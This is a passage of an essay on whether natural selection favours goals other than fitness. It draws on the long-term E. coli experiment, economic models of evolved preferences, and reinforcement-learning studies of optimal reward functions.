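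Kaznatcheev points out that a hard landscape would produce this kind of slow, continuing improvement. But Wiser and colleagues had already derived the same curve from two simpler causes. Each helpful mutation tends to add less when the bacteria are already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations compete.

The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the experiment at 73,500 generations. It later resumed and moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where it has passed 80,000 generations. The populations are still adapting to an environment that has hardly changed since 1988.

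In some ways the bacteria have specialised. Within about 2,000 generations, all twelve populations lost the ability to live on ribose, a sugar absent from their flasks. Deleting the ribose genes gave them an advantage of 1 or 2%. However, Nicholas Leiby and Christopher Marx found in 2014 that such losses were less widespread than earlier tests had suggested. After 50,000 generations, many populations grew better than their ancestor on foods they had not encountered during the experiment. Declines were most common in populations that had evolved high mutation rates, which suggests that unused abilities mostly decayed because selection had stopped maintaining them.

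One population evolved the ability to consume citrate after about 31,000 generations, which took about 15 years. The citrate had been in the liquid from the start, as an additive that binds metals. The other eleven populations have not evolved this ability, although each has produced an immense number of mutants.

In one sense, the bacteria have become worse at producing descendants. *The stagnation paradox* (2021) notes that evolved populations yield fewer cells than the ancestor when each grows alone, partly because the evolved cells are larger. Selection favored bacteria that took a larger share of each flask, even if the flask then held fewer cells in total.

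The experiment gives no sign that stronger selection produces general fitness-seeking, but fitness-seeking would have had little benefit in the flask. The temperature, the sugar and the daily routine stay the same, so a bacterium gains nothing from an ability to cope with surprises. Krakauer (2011), in *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization*, proposes as a general principle that organisms cannot be more complex than the environment that selects them. The improvements on unfamiliar foods are probably side effects of better growth overall.

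Large numbers also help these bacteria less than one might expect, because they reproduce asexually. Helpful mutations in different cells cannot combine, and a slightly helpful one often dies out because a rival lineage has a better one. A fairer test, which no one has run, would use large populations of sexually reproducing animals that can plan, in surroundings that keep changing in new ways.

### How much weakness can explain

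Selection of any ordinary strength has had too little time to stop people from eating too much sugar or having small families, so weak selection does not explain these behaviors. A new variant that raised reproduction by 10% would need about 100 generations, or 2,600 years, to go from one copy in 20,000 to half of all copies. Variants that are already common could spread sooner, but cheap sugar and reliable contraception are only a few generations old.

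Weak selection also doesn't explain large errors in situations that a species has faced often and for a long time. For example, the wasp that pollinates the sycamore fig produces extra sons when it shares a fig with another species. Genetic drift could not preserve a mistake that reduces fitness so much in a population of millions.

The weakness of selection is a better explanation for why animals cope badly with rare events. Suppose the ability to work out what raises fitness gave our ancestors a 10% advantage, but only in the one generation in 2,000 when conditions changed so much that their usual desires misled them. Averaged over all generations, the advantage is 1 in 20,000, so in a population of 10,000, chance would have influenced whether the ability spread about as much as selection did. In a population of ten million, selection would have favoured the ability even if such changes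 were much rarer.

This holds only if the ability does not reduce fitness in ordinary generations. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that stops to calculate may lose its food to one that eats immediately. If the ability reduced fitness by one part in 1,000 in every ordinary generation, the loss would be about twenty times the average benefit. Stronger selection would then eliminate the ability more reliably.

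## Why selection can favour goals other than fitness

Even an animal that could calculate effortlessly might lack the facts to work out how to leave more descendants. Stronger selection would not fix this, because the best available design might be to pursue things the animal can perceive, such as food. Psychologists and economists have argued for this in different ways, and economists have also used models to show when the argument fails.

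### What one lifetime cannot teach

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue against the idea that the human mind is one all-purpose learner with no inherited content. A domain here is a kind of problem that our ancestors repeatedly faced, such as finding food or avoiding predators. A domain-general mechanism uses the same procedures for all such problems. Cosmides and Tooby give three reasons why a mind made only of domain-general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive and reproducing.

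One reason is that success means different things in different domains. Anyone who learns by trial and error needs a way to recognise an error. Having sex with a close relative usually lowers fitness, but so does refusing to help a close relative when helping is easy and would benefit them a lot. Someone who learned not to have sex with relatives, and generalised this to avoiding them altogether, would do badly.

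This alone doesn't rule out a fitness-maximizer. A good opening move in chess looks different from a good endgame move, but winning is the standard for both. Similarly, a creature that could predict how each act would affect its fitness would need only one definition of error. The argument therefore depends on whether any creature could make those predictions.

Cosmides and Tooby's second reason is that a mind could not work out from experience which acts increase fitness. An act's effects on descendants take generations to appear, and they can be seen only as averages over many lives. A child who dies of a snakebite can't learn from it to fear snakes, and no hunter-gatherer could follow enough families to measure the harm done by inbreeding. Selection works without these observations, because people who handled snakes or mated with siblings left fewer descendants whether or not anyone noticed.

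Suppose a daughter can help her brother, but would then expect to have one fewer offspring. By Hamilton's rule, selection favours genes that make her help only if he gains more than two offspring. Selection also favours genes that make the brother press for help whenever he would gain more than half an offspring, because his own gain counts in full and her loss counts half. Their mother is equally related to both, so selection favours genes that make her encourage the help whenever his gain is greater than his sister's loss.

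| Offspring the brother gains | Daughter | Mother | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Should refuse | Should discourage it | Should ask |
| 1.5 | Should refuse | Should encourage it | Should ask |
| 3 | Should help | Should encourage it | Should ask |

If the brother would gain 1.5 offspring, the daughter's mother and brother will both urge her to help, but helping would lower her own inclusive fitness. She cannot detect this mistake from anything she observes. She also cannot learn the right rule from her family, because selection has given each of them reasons to teach her a different one. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that she must inherit the rule. She could inherit it as an intermediate goal, such as caring about her brother to a certain degree compared with herself, rather than as a formula.

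The third reason is that options multiply too fast to examine them all. Ten possible acts at each of ten steps make ten billion plans. A creature with no inherited hints about which plans matter would take too long to decide how to escape a predator. This explains why selection would favour hints, but not why it would favour goals other than fitness. A creature could use hints to pursue any goal, including fitness, just as Deep Blue used them to win at chess.

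### The dispute over specialised mechanisms

People also learn to play chess, program computers and do statistics, none of which their ancestors did. Humans master a far wider range of new tasks than chimpanzees do, and it is hard to see how even a very long list of mechanisms for ancestral problems could explain this.

Cosmides and Tooby reply that selection could not have favoured an ability because it would help with problems that had not yet arisen. They add that people handle such problems poorly and unevenly, probably by using various mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

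Nobody's ancestors left more children by being good at chess, but the mechanisms people use for chess may still be general. If our ancestors kept meeting unfamiliar animals, places and rivals, then unfamiliarity was a recurring problem, and selection could have favoured a general skill at dealing with it.

The best-known evidence for a specialised mechanism comes from the Wason selection task. Experimenters give people a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and ask which cards they must turn over to check whether any card breaks it. Most people do badly, but they do much better when the rule is a social contract, such as "if you take the fruit, you pay for it", and they are looking for cheats.

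Another version of the experiment tests whether people are looking for cheats or just reasoning well about a familiar topic. Experimenters reverse the rule to "if you pay for the fruit, you take it". Logically, only people who pay and take nothing break this rule. Most subjects still look for people who took fruit without paying, which is logically incorrect but would catch a cheat. Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, think this suggests a specialised procedure, though they note that some general rule other than standard logic might produce the same answers.

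Wheeler and Atkinson also point out that a mind can have specialised information without specialised procedures. A general reasoner could be born knowing that snakes are dangerous, which would deal with the problem of facts that nobody can learn in one lifetime. Inherited information could also keep the number of options manageable, provided that the reasoner consulted only the relevant part. Their example is Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms. It reasoned with general logic, but its designers had given it knowledge of its small world.

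Even so, Wheeler and Atkinson expected specialised procedures to outperform general ones, and so to win under selection, partly because of how AI systems of the time performed. That evidence is now out of date, because engineers have since used general learning methods to build systems that write, program and prove theorems, although these systems are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

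Most of this dispute concerns how people achieve their goals, but Cosmides and Tooby have a stronger case about the goals themselves. A general reasoner can learn where to find fruit, but it cannot easily learn from its own experience how much eating fruit affects its number of descendants.

### Tastes that carry ancestral experience

Economists who study the evolution of preferences often compare natural selection to the owner of a firm (the principal) and an organism to its manager (the agent). The manager knows more about the daily business, so the owner leaves the decisions to him and sets his pay to reward good ones. Kenneth Binmore applied the comparison to evolution in 1994, and Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001) developed it.

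Economists solve the owner's problem to find out which design selection would eventually produce. Comparing selection to an owner is useful because selection and the organism draw on different information. A forager can see which trees are in fruit today. Over thousands of generations, people who liked fruit left more descendants than those who didn't. An inherited liking for fruit gives the forager the benefit of that history, and she can use what she knows about the trees to find fruit.

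Robson argues that she cares about fruit for its own sake, rather than only about children, because she has too few children to learn from experience which foods help her have them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, illustrate this with two options. Option A brings two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. Someone who does not know the probabilities tries each option once, then commits to whichever brought more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie.

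A does better in the trial with probability 4/9, and the two tie with probability 4/9. She therefore chooses A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3, and makes the wrong choice a third of the time. Leaving aside the trial, she has about 1.56 offspring on average, while someone born with a liking for A has 1.67. After 100 generations, the second person's descendants would outnumber the first's by nearly a thousand to one.

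People eat many thousands of meals but have only a few children, so they can learn quickly which places supply food. *Why would nature give individuals utility functions?* (Robson, 2001) models someone who chooses repeatedly between two sources of food whose quality she does not know at first. Her rate of having offspring depends on how much she eats. The paper proves that a simple rule of thumb does as well as possible if it values each amount of food by the rate of reproduction it brings. It also proves that any rule that does equally well under all conditions must behave as if it valued food this way.

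Robson therefore expects selection to produce a fairly coherent agent with a stable goal other than fitness. He adds that valuing everything on a single scale reduces the information a creature must inherit. With 100 foods, it would need 4,950 separate preferences to cover every pair, but only 100 scores if it scored each food. The scores also make its choices consistent, since it can't prefer figs to nuts, nuts to roots and roots to figs.

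But the small-sample argument applies only to a creature that learns just from how its own children fare. If the person choosing between A and B could watch a hundred neighbours try each, she would almost never choose wrongly. People do observe their neighbours and can tell each other what they have seen, but to use this information they would have to separate the effect of a food from everything else that differs between families.

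### Feelings with a limited range

If selection makes food rewarding to an organism, selection also shapes how the reward varies with the amount of food. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005) models a forager who chooses where to look for fruit and then feels more or less happy with what she finds. The model assumes that her happiness has a minimum and a maximum, because bodies can produce only so much emotion, and that she cannot tell two plans apart if she expects almost the same happiness from each.

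Suppose she finds 50 fruits on average in one valley and 48 in another, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. If her happiness rose steadily from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 100 fruits, she would expect 0.50 from the first valley and 0.48 from the second, and might not notice the difference. If instead she felt happy (1) whenever she found at least 49 fruits and unhappy (0) otherwise, she would expect about 0.54 from the first and 0.46 from the second, a difference four times as large.

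Rayo and Becker prove that a sharp step of this kind is optimal in their model. The step has to move when conditions change. In a season when the valleys yield 100 and 96 fruits, a step at 49 would leave her equally happy in either valley, so she would have no reason to prefer the better one. The best place for the step is close to the harvest she could expect if she chose well. Her own past harvests and her neighbours' current ones help indicate the size of that harvest, and Rayo and Becker use this to explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others.

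Changing feelings are not good evidence that an organism lacks a stable goal. The forager's happiness may look erratic, because the same basket of fruit pleases her one year and disappoints her the next. But she prefers the valley with more fruit in every season, so her choices all serve the same end.

*The Evolutionary Foundations of Preferences* (Robson and Samuelson 2026), a book that Cambridge University Press scheduled for September, combines models like these with evidence from neuroscience. According to Robson and Robalino, Robson and Samuelson's newer work distinguishes three ideas of utility. In economics, utility is usually just a compact description of what someone chooses. Utility is "substantive" if it also exists as measurable brain activity that causes the choices, and "hedonic" if that activity is also felt as pleasure. Robson and Samuelson argue that utility is substantive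 and, more tentatively, that it is hedonic.

A creature can behave as though it had a goal without any part of it computing how good its options are. However, Robson and Robalino cite a 2014 experiment in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz gave two monkeys many choices between certain and uncertain amounts of juice, and used the choices to work out how much the monkeys valued each amount. They then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded neurons that produce dopamine. The neurons' firing rates closely followed the values, but the experiment used only two monkeys and one kind of reward, and neuroscientists disagree about whether dopamine mainly drives learning or wanting.

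Activity in the brain is also noisy. In a simple model that Robson and Robalino describe, a creature can perceive only which of several ranges a reward falls into, and it has to guess when two rewards fall into the same range. If a single line divides the ranges, the best place for it is the median reward, and the creature then chooses the smaller of two rewards 25% of the time. With nine lines, placed so that each range is equally likely, the error rate falls to 5%. The lines have to move when rewards become larger or smaller.

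The lines take time to move, which can affect what a creature chooses. If rewards keep growing, the lines lag behind and each new reward seems better than usual. A person who correctly anticipates this and wants the highest average utility may prefer a rising income over a comparable steady one. Unlike in Rayo and Becker's model, a mechanism for telling rewards apart can then change what the person pursues.

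### A reward for the act itself

The foragers in these models draw correct conclusions from what they observe, or nearly do so with enough experience. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask what selection would favour when a creature systematically misjudges its situation.

In their model, a creature can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability *p*, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. If it rejects the option, it succeeds with probability *q*. It cannot see either probability directly, and receives only a noisy signal of each, *s_p* and *s_q*. It turns both signals into estimates using the same rule, *φ*, under which a higher signal always gives a higher estimate. The true advantage of accepting and the creature's estimate of it are:

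Δ = *p* − *q*

δ = *φ*(*s_p*) − *φ*(*s_q*)

The creature gets a utility of 1 from success and 0 from failure. It also gets a utility of *y* from accepting, whatever happens afterwards, so it accepts whenever δ + *y* is greater than zero. If *y* is zero, it eats only because it thinks eating will help it survive. If *y* is positive, it also enjoys eating.

Samuelson and Swinkels's Proposition 1 states that the best value of *y* for fitness satisfies:

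E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0

The left-hand side is the average true advantage of accepting when the creature's estimate is exactly −*y*, the point at which it is indifferent. If accepting were better on average at that point, a slightly higher *y* would make the creature accept, and it would survive more often. If accepting were worse, a slightly lower *y* would help. So selection can still improve *y* unless the average is zero. The proof assumes that the average true advantage never falls as the creature's estimate rises.

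So *y* should correct the creature's mistakes in close cases, not its average mistake. Suppose that when the creature estimates the advantage of eating as *t*, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5*t*. If the estimate is usually about 0.6, the true advantage is usually about 0.4, so the creature normally overrates eating. But when it thinks eating and not eating are equally good, eating is better by 0.1 on average. Eating is better on average whenever the estimate is above −0.2, so the best *y* is 0.2, which makes the creature even more inclined to eat.

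The best *y* is also larger when the creature's judgement is less informative. If the true advantage averaged 0.1 + 0.1*t*, the best *y* would be 1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why people cannot keep from blinking for more than a few seconds. Blinking protects the eyes, and a person who thinks it is a good time to stop is unlikely to have a good reason.

In their second example, eating brings success with a probability *p* that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the creature observes *p* perfectly. Not eating always brings success with probability 1/3, but the creature doesn't know this. Its signal about not eating is a random number between 0 and 1, and it takes both signals at face value.

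When the two signals are equal, *p* could be anything from 0 to 1, so it averages 1/2. The creature is indifferent, but eating is better by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. More generally, when its estimate of the advantage is *t*, *p* averages (1 + *t*)/2, which gives:

E{Δ | δ = *t*} = 1/6 + *t*/2

This is zero when *t* = −1/3, so the best *y* is 1/3. The creature then eats even when it thinks that eating lowers its chance of success, as long as the estimated loss is less than a third. Its overall chance of success rises from 50% to about 52.5%. (Researchers have also found rewards of this kind emerging in computer simulations.)

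When *y* is zero and the creature must use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, it eats whenever *s_p* is larger than *s_q*, whatever the rule is. Selection therefore can't improve its choices by improving its beliefs. If the creature could use a different rule for each signal, it could learn to ignore the useless one and would not need to enjoy eating.

The result depends on this restriction. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for everything is unrealistic, but argue that real minds must still be too coarse to have a suitable rule for every situation. They also argue that selection can change tastes more easily than beliefs. If people differ slightly in how much they like carrots, selection can favour whichever taste works best. It would be far harder for selection to build a brain that knows about vitamin A and its effects on health, since even our present limited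 knowledge of nutrition fills thousands of pages. The contrast is plausible, though they do not measure how much harder it would be.

The same reasoning may explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning before the fatal bite, and has a 63% chance of dying within 1,000 crossings. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating it is twice as deadly as crossing the swamp, but someone who wrongly believes it is safe will almost certainly survive, learn from the illness and stop. An inherited fear is therefore more useful for snakes, because people cannot safely learn about them from experience.

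### Why an uneaten steak can be unpleasant

So far *y* has had one value, but the creature may judge some situations better than others. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of a hunter who likes steak. He may have good reason to think today's hunt would be dangerous, because he has seen the weather and the tracks. If a steak is in front of him and he thinks he doesn't need it, his judgement is less reliable, because he can learn little from several good years about whether there will be a famine next year.

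If he simply liked steak a great deal, he would eat the one in front of him but also go on hunts he rightly thought too dangerous. If he liked it only a little, he would stay home on dangerous days but too often leave available food uneaten. A moderate liking would be a compromise between the two mistakes.

Selection can do better by making him feel worse when he leaves a steak that he can see and smell. Let *z* be the utility of turning down an option that is present to the senses. The push towards eating is then *y* for a steak he would have to hunt, and *y* − *z* for a steak in front of him. Proposition 2 states that the best *z* is zero only if there is one estimate, *t**, at which eating and not eating are equally good on average in both situations:

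E{Δ₁ | δ₁ = *t**} = E{Δ₂ | δ₂ = *t**} = 0

Here 1 stands for the hunt and 2 for the steak at hand. There is no particular reason for the two to coincide, so the best design generally includes a nonzero *z*.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, not eating gives the hunter a fixed 1/2 chance of success, but his signal about that chance is again a random number between 0 and 1. His chance of success is between 3/8 and 3/4 if he eats a steak that is already at hand, and between 1/8 and 1 if he has to hunt for it. The average is 9/16 in both cases, and he observes the exact chance in both. But hunts vary more, so he is more likely to be right when he thinks a hunt is a bad idea than when he thinks the same of eating the steak at hand. The best push towards eating is therefore 3/8 for the steak at hand and 1/8 for the hunt. Selection can produce both pushes with *y* = 1/8 and *z* = −1/4.

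Such a person prefers salad to steak when the steak is in the freezer, but may prefer steak when it is on the table. He might also avoid a steakhouse where he is sure he would order salad, because sitting near the steak would be unpleasant. Standard economics would call him irrational, since the value he puts on a salad depends on options he doesn't choose. Psychologists have often observed this behaviour. Samuelson and Swinkels show that it could be part of the best design available to selection, and need not be an error or a result of modern surroundings.

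The model does not show that this is the correct explanation. It predicts that the options in view will generally matter, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on details of ancestral conditions that nobody can observe. In another of the paper's examples, the best design discourages the creature from accepting in the situation where its information is better, and does not influence its choice in the other. The argument also requires that selection could not solve the problem more directly, for instance by making the hunter sufficiently afraid of predators.

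Unlike Robson's model, this explanation, if right, gives some support to the view that selection favours messy agency. An observer who assumed that the hunter put a fixed value on food and safety would often predict his choices wrongly, but one who knew that he disliked leaving a visible steak uneaten could predict them quite well. Whether he counts as having a stable goal therefore depends partly on how much detail a description of the goal may include.

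### When valuing only descendants does better

Samuelson and Swinkels's argument also implies that a creature that fully understands the causes and probabilities in its world does strictly better by valuing only its expected number of descendants than by also valuing acts such as eating. The inherited reward for such acts is useful only because it corrects mistakes, so it doesn't help a creature that makes no mistakes on average in close cases.

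The example with exact figures shows both results. Suppose a second creature knows that not eating brings success a third of the time. If it cares only about success, it eats exactly when *p* is above 1/3. If it also has the other creature's liking for eating, it always eats, even when it knows that this is a mistake. Their chances of success are:

| | Cares only about success | Also enjoys eating (*y* = 1/3) |
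|---|---|---|
| Does not know the chance of success without eating | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Knows it | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The taste makes the ignorant creature more successful but the knowledgeable one less so. The knowledgeable creature with the simple goal does best, so ignorance reduces fitness even with the best taste selection can produce. In this example, that taste makes up for somewhat less than half of the fitness lost through ignorance.

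Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They suppose that some relevant facts stay the same over evolutionary time, while others are local and visible to the individual. If the individual knows both kinds, it is optimal for selection to make it care only about offspring. But no one is born knowing, for example, that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's health. Instead, people seem to like the smell of those whose immune systems are compatible with their own.

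Rayo and Robson show that when an individual knows only the local facts, selection can still produce the best choices if it adds a suitable reward for acts to the value of offspring. The individual would give up some expected offspring for more food, yet would leave more descendants on average than one who cared only about offspring. Unlike in Samuelson and Swinkels's example, no fitness is lost. The result requires strong assumptions, including that selection can adjust the reward precisely.

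A creature that learns more about one option still needs an inherited reward if it misjudges the alternative, so valuing only descendants is not the best design for it. In a further example by Samuelson and Swinkels, not eating brings success one time in six, and the creature again has no useful information about that chance. As its information about eating improves from useless to perfect, the best reward for eating falls, but only to 2/3.

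Human ancestors were in much the same position. They knew a great deal about where to find food and how to win allies, but very little about how these things affected their number of descendants. For example, Samuelson and Swinkels say that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth only about 2% of the time, and that the chance varies widely with age and health. Even extremely strong selection on creatures with such gaps in their knowledge would favour desires for food, sex and status.

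People have inherited tastes that suited ancestors who knew much less about nutrition and reproduction. A man who eats too much sugar despite understanding what it does to his health resembles the knowledgeable creature that still enjoys eating. According to these models, selection would now favour people who cared more about descendants and less about sugar, if their understanding was reliable enough. No known species has had such an understanding for long enough to show whether selection would produce that change.

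## Experiments with simulated agents whose rewards were chosen for fitness

Computer scientists can change how much a simple program sees or how far ahead it plans, and search for the best goal to give it in each case. This is similar to giving a species more foresight and watching which desires evolve, which nobody can do. The search can be so thorough that weak selection cannot explain the result.

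These experiments use reinforcement learning. The agent is a program acting in a simulated world. After every step it receives a number called a reward, and it learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward function sets the reward for each situation, so it is in effect the agent's goal.

In a common method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward it will get if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it revises the estimate:

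*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *b*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent just received, *s*′ is its new situation, and the maximum is over the actions *b* available there. The learning rate *α* controls how much one experience changes the estimate, and *γ*, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one.

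### The optimal reward problem

Engineers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked whether a different reward might work better. They scored each agent on a separate measure of fitness, such as how much it ate in its lifetime, and defined the optimal reward function as:

*r** = arg max E[*F*(*h*)]

In this formula, *h* is the history of one lifetime of an agent that learns from reward function *r* in a randomly chosen world, and *F*(*h*) is the fitness of that lifetime. Finding *r** is called the optimal reward problem. Every agent starts life without experience, and the search compares reward functions only by the fitness of whole lifetimes, so the search is a simple form of indirect selection.

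The candidate reward functions always include one that rewards fitness itself, so the winner cannot do worse than that one, apart from errors in measurement. The experiments can show how much better the winner does and what it rewards.

In one experiment, food and water were in two corners of a grid. The agent gained fitness on every step that it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness itself, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, and all those that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04. Agents penalised too heavily for thirst drank more but ate less.

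### Two boxes of food

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in which the useful activity was further removed from eating. The world was a 6×6 grid, divided by walls into four areas, with boxes in two of its four corners. The boxes stayed in place throughout an agent's life but could be in different corners for another agent.

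A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the agent had to eat at once or the food escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing on each step. Each meal added one point of fitness and satisfied the agent's hunger for one step.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on its location. In the "constant" condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the "step" condition, they lived for 20,000 steps, but there was no food for the first 10,000. The table gives the best reward function for each condition, along with the best one based only on fitness.

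| Agent's situation | Constant: best | Constant: fitness-based | Step: best | Step: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
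| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function encouraged agents to open boxes, and those agents ate more over their lifetimes than agents with the best fitness-based reward. In the step condition, opening a box still brought a small penalty of −0.01, but a hungry agent preferred that to the −0.05 it got for anything else.

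This preference was useful before there was any food. For the first 10,000 steps, an agent with the fitness-based reward received −0.01 whatever it did, so it had no incentive to learn where the boxes were. An agent rewarded for opening boxes had already learned to reach and open them when the food appeared. It also ran back and forth between the two boxes, while the fitness-based agent mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

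Some reward functions made agents open boxes even more often, but those agents did not stop to eat. The best reward function therefore had to balance opening boxes against eating. The researchers chose the 10% closing rate so that running between the boxes would be worthwhile. The experiment shows that strong selection can favour a taste for something other than fitness, but not how often it would do so in worlds not designed for the purpose.

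Singh and colleagues accept that with enough time, an unchanging world and a suitable learning method, a simple fitness-based reward would lead an agent to the behaviour that maximizes fitness. But the agents in this experiment did not live long enough to learn that behaviour fully. Even a longer-lived agent would lose fitness through the mistakes it made while learning.

### Varying how far ahead an agent can plan

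Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, then varied the agent's limitations directly. A designer, standing in for natural selection, wants a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird lives on a 3×3 grid with three dead-end corridors, with one worm at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two.

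The bird learns how its actions change the world and plans a fixed number of steps ahead. With the designer's reward, it gets 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. If it can plan only three steps ahead and the worm is six steps away, every plan it considers brings a reward of 0, so it moves at random even though it can see the worm.

The alternative rewards added a bonus for doing something the bird had not done recently. The bonus was proportional to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. This value is 0 if that was one step ago, 0.9 if it was ten and 0.99 if it was a hundred. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on eating and on the bonus at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

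At depth 0, the bird did not plan, so its reward made no difference. At depths between 0 and 8, the best substitute reward helped a lot, because the bonus made the bird search the corridors systematically. In some cases, a bird with the substitute did as well as one that planned two steps further with the designer's reward. The advantage was greatest at an intermediate depth and disappeared at depth 8, where the bird could always plan far enough to reach the worm, so its planning was in effect unbounded.

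The search for rewards was equally thorough at every depth, so the strength of selection cannot explain why the advantage changed. This supports the view that selection favours substitute goals because agents are limited in what they can work out. It also suggests that a small improvement in intelligence does not necessarily bring a creature's goals closer to fitness, since a bird that can plan a little may benefit more from a substitute goal than one that cannot plan at all.

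### A bird that cannot see the worm

In a second experiment, the bird could plan any number of steps ahead, but could see a worm only when they were in the same square. It also didn't remember which corridors it had checked since its last meal. Sorg and colleagues measured the bird's average return over 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's own reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
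| Random movement | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best substitute reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | about 23,060 |

The bird that cared only about eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It had learned that worms sometimes appeared at a certain spot, but could not account for having already checked there, so it kept going back. The unbounded agent kept track of where the worm could still be.

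The best substitute reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the bird had not done recently. A bird with this reward caught about 65% as many worms as the unbounded agent, although its beliefs about where to find food were as poor as before. Its preference for variety made up for a fault in its judgement, as inherited tastes do in Samuelson and Swinkels's model.

This goal is less stable than a simple desire for worms. An action loses its appeal as soon as the bird takes it, so the bird's preferences among the corridors keep changing, yet it plans as though its current bonuses will last. Someone who knew the rule for the bonus could still predict its behaviour well, unlike someone who assumed that it consistently valued particular places.

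### The conjecture about unbounded agents

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unbounded agents gain nothing from goals that differ from their designer's, and that substitute goals therefore become less useful as designers become able to build less limited agents. The part about unbounded agents follows from the definition in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), which defines an unbounded agent as the best possible way to choose actions from past experience, so no other agent can do better, whatever its goal.

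How quickly the benefit shrinks as agents improve is an empirical question, and the planning experiment tested it in only one very small world. The conjecture also does not imply that selection would give an unbounded agent fitness as its goal. If an agent with some other goal behaved the same way as one pursuing fitness in every situation that arose, the two would be equally fit, and selection would not favor either goal. The difference would matter only if a new situation led them to act differently.

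Sorg's thesis also shows how much a useful goal can differ from the designer's. In a world called Fish-or-Bait, a fish is worth 1 to the designer and a worm only 0.04. Worms are easy to eat, but to catch a fish the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it. The agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn this.

Agents that live for less than 12,000 steps do best with a small reward for worms and none for fish. For lifetimes between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewards worms and penalises eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. Such an agent could learn to fish, but would not live long enough to make up for the time spent learning. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favours fish and penalises worms. An agent with the designer's preferences does better by fishing only if it lives for at least 40,000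 steps.

Selection could therefore make a short-lived creature dislike the best food in its world. If its descendants lived longer, they would at first inherit this dislike even though it no longer helped them, and more time to learn would not remove it.

Substitute goals can also work outside the world researchers chose them for. Sorg and colleagues tested two worlds that made an agent's model of its surroundings less accurate, one with a dark room and one with a strong wind. In both, the best reward discouraged the agent from going where its predictions were often wrong. In the windy world, an agent with the reward selected for the dark room ate 0.0782 worms per step, nearly as many as with the reward selected for the wind (0.0806) and more than twice as many as with the designer's reward (0.0335). The reward transferred because both worlds caused the same kind of difficulty.

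### Later experiments

More recent experiments have used larger searches and different kinds of reward. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) replaced the short list of candidate rewards with a neural network that computed the reward from everything that had happened so far in the agent's life. They trained the network over many lifetimes to increase the agent's total score on the task.

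In one simulated world, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. The network learned to reward the agent for visiting new places until it found the goal, and then for returning to it. In another world, two objects swapped values every 250 rounds. The network learned to penalise the agent for choosing the better object shortly before each swap, which made the agent more ready to switch. The score did not include curiosity or readiness to switch, but both helped the agent increase it.

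In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) tested rewards that depended on comparisons, much like the forager's happiness in Rayo and Becker's model. Their agents could be rewarded for the food they found, for doing better than they expected, for doing better than a fixed aspiration level, or for a mixture of these. In a simple grid, agents rewarded only by comparison with the aspiration level scored 2,097 on average, while agents rewarded only for food scored 1,322. Places without food fell short of the aspiration level and so gave a negative reward, which led the first group to move on to places they had not tried.

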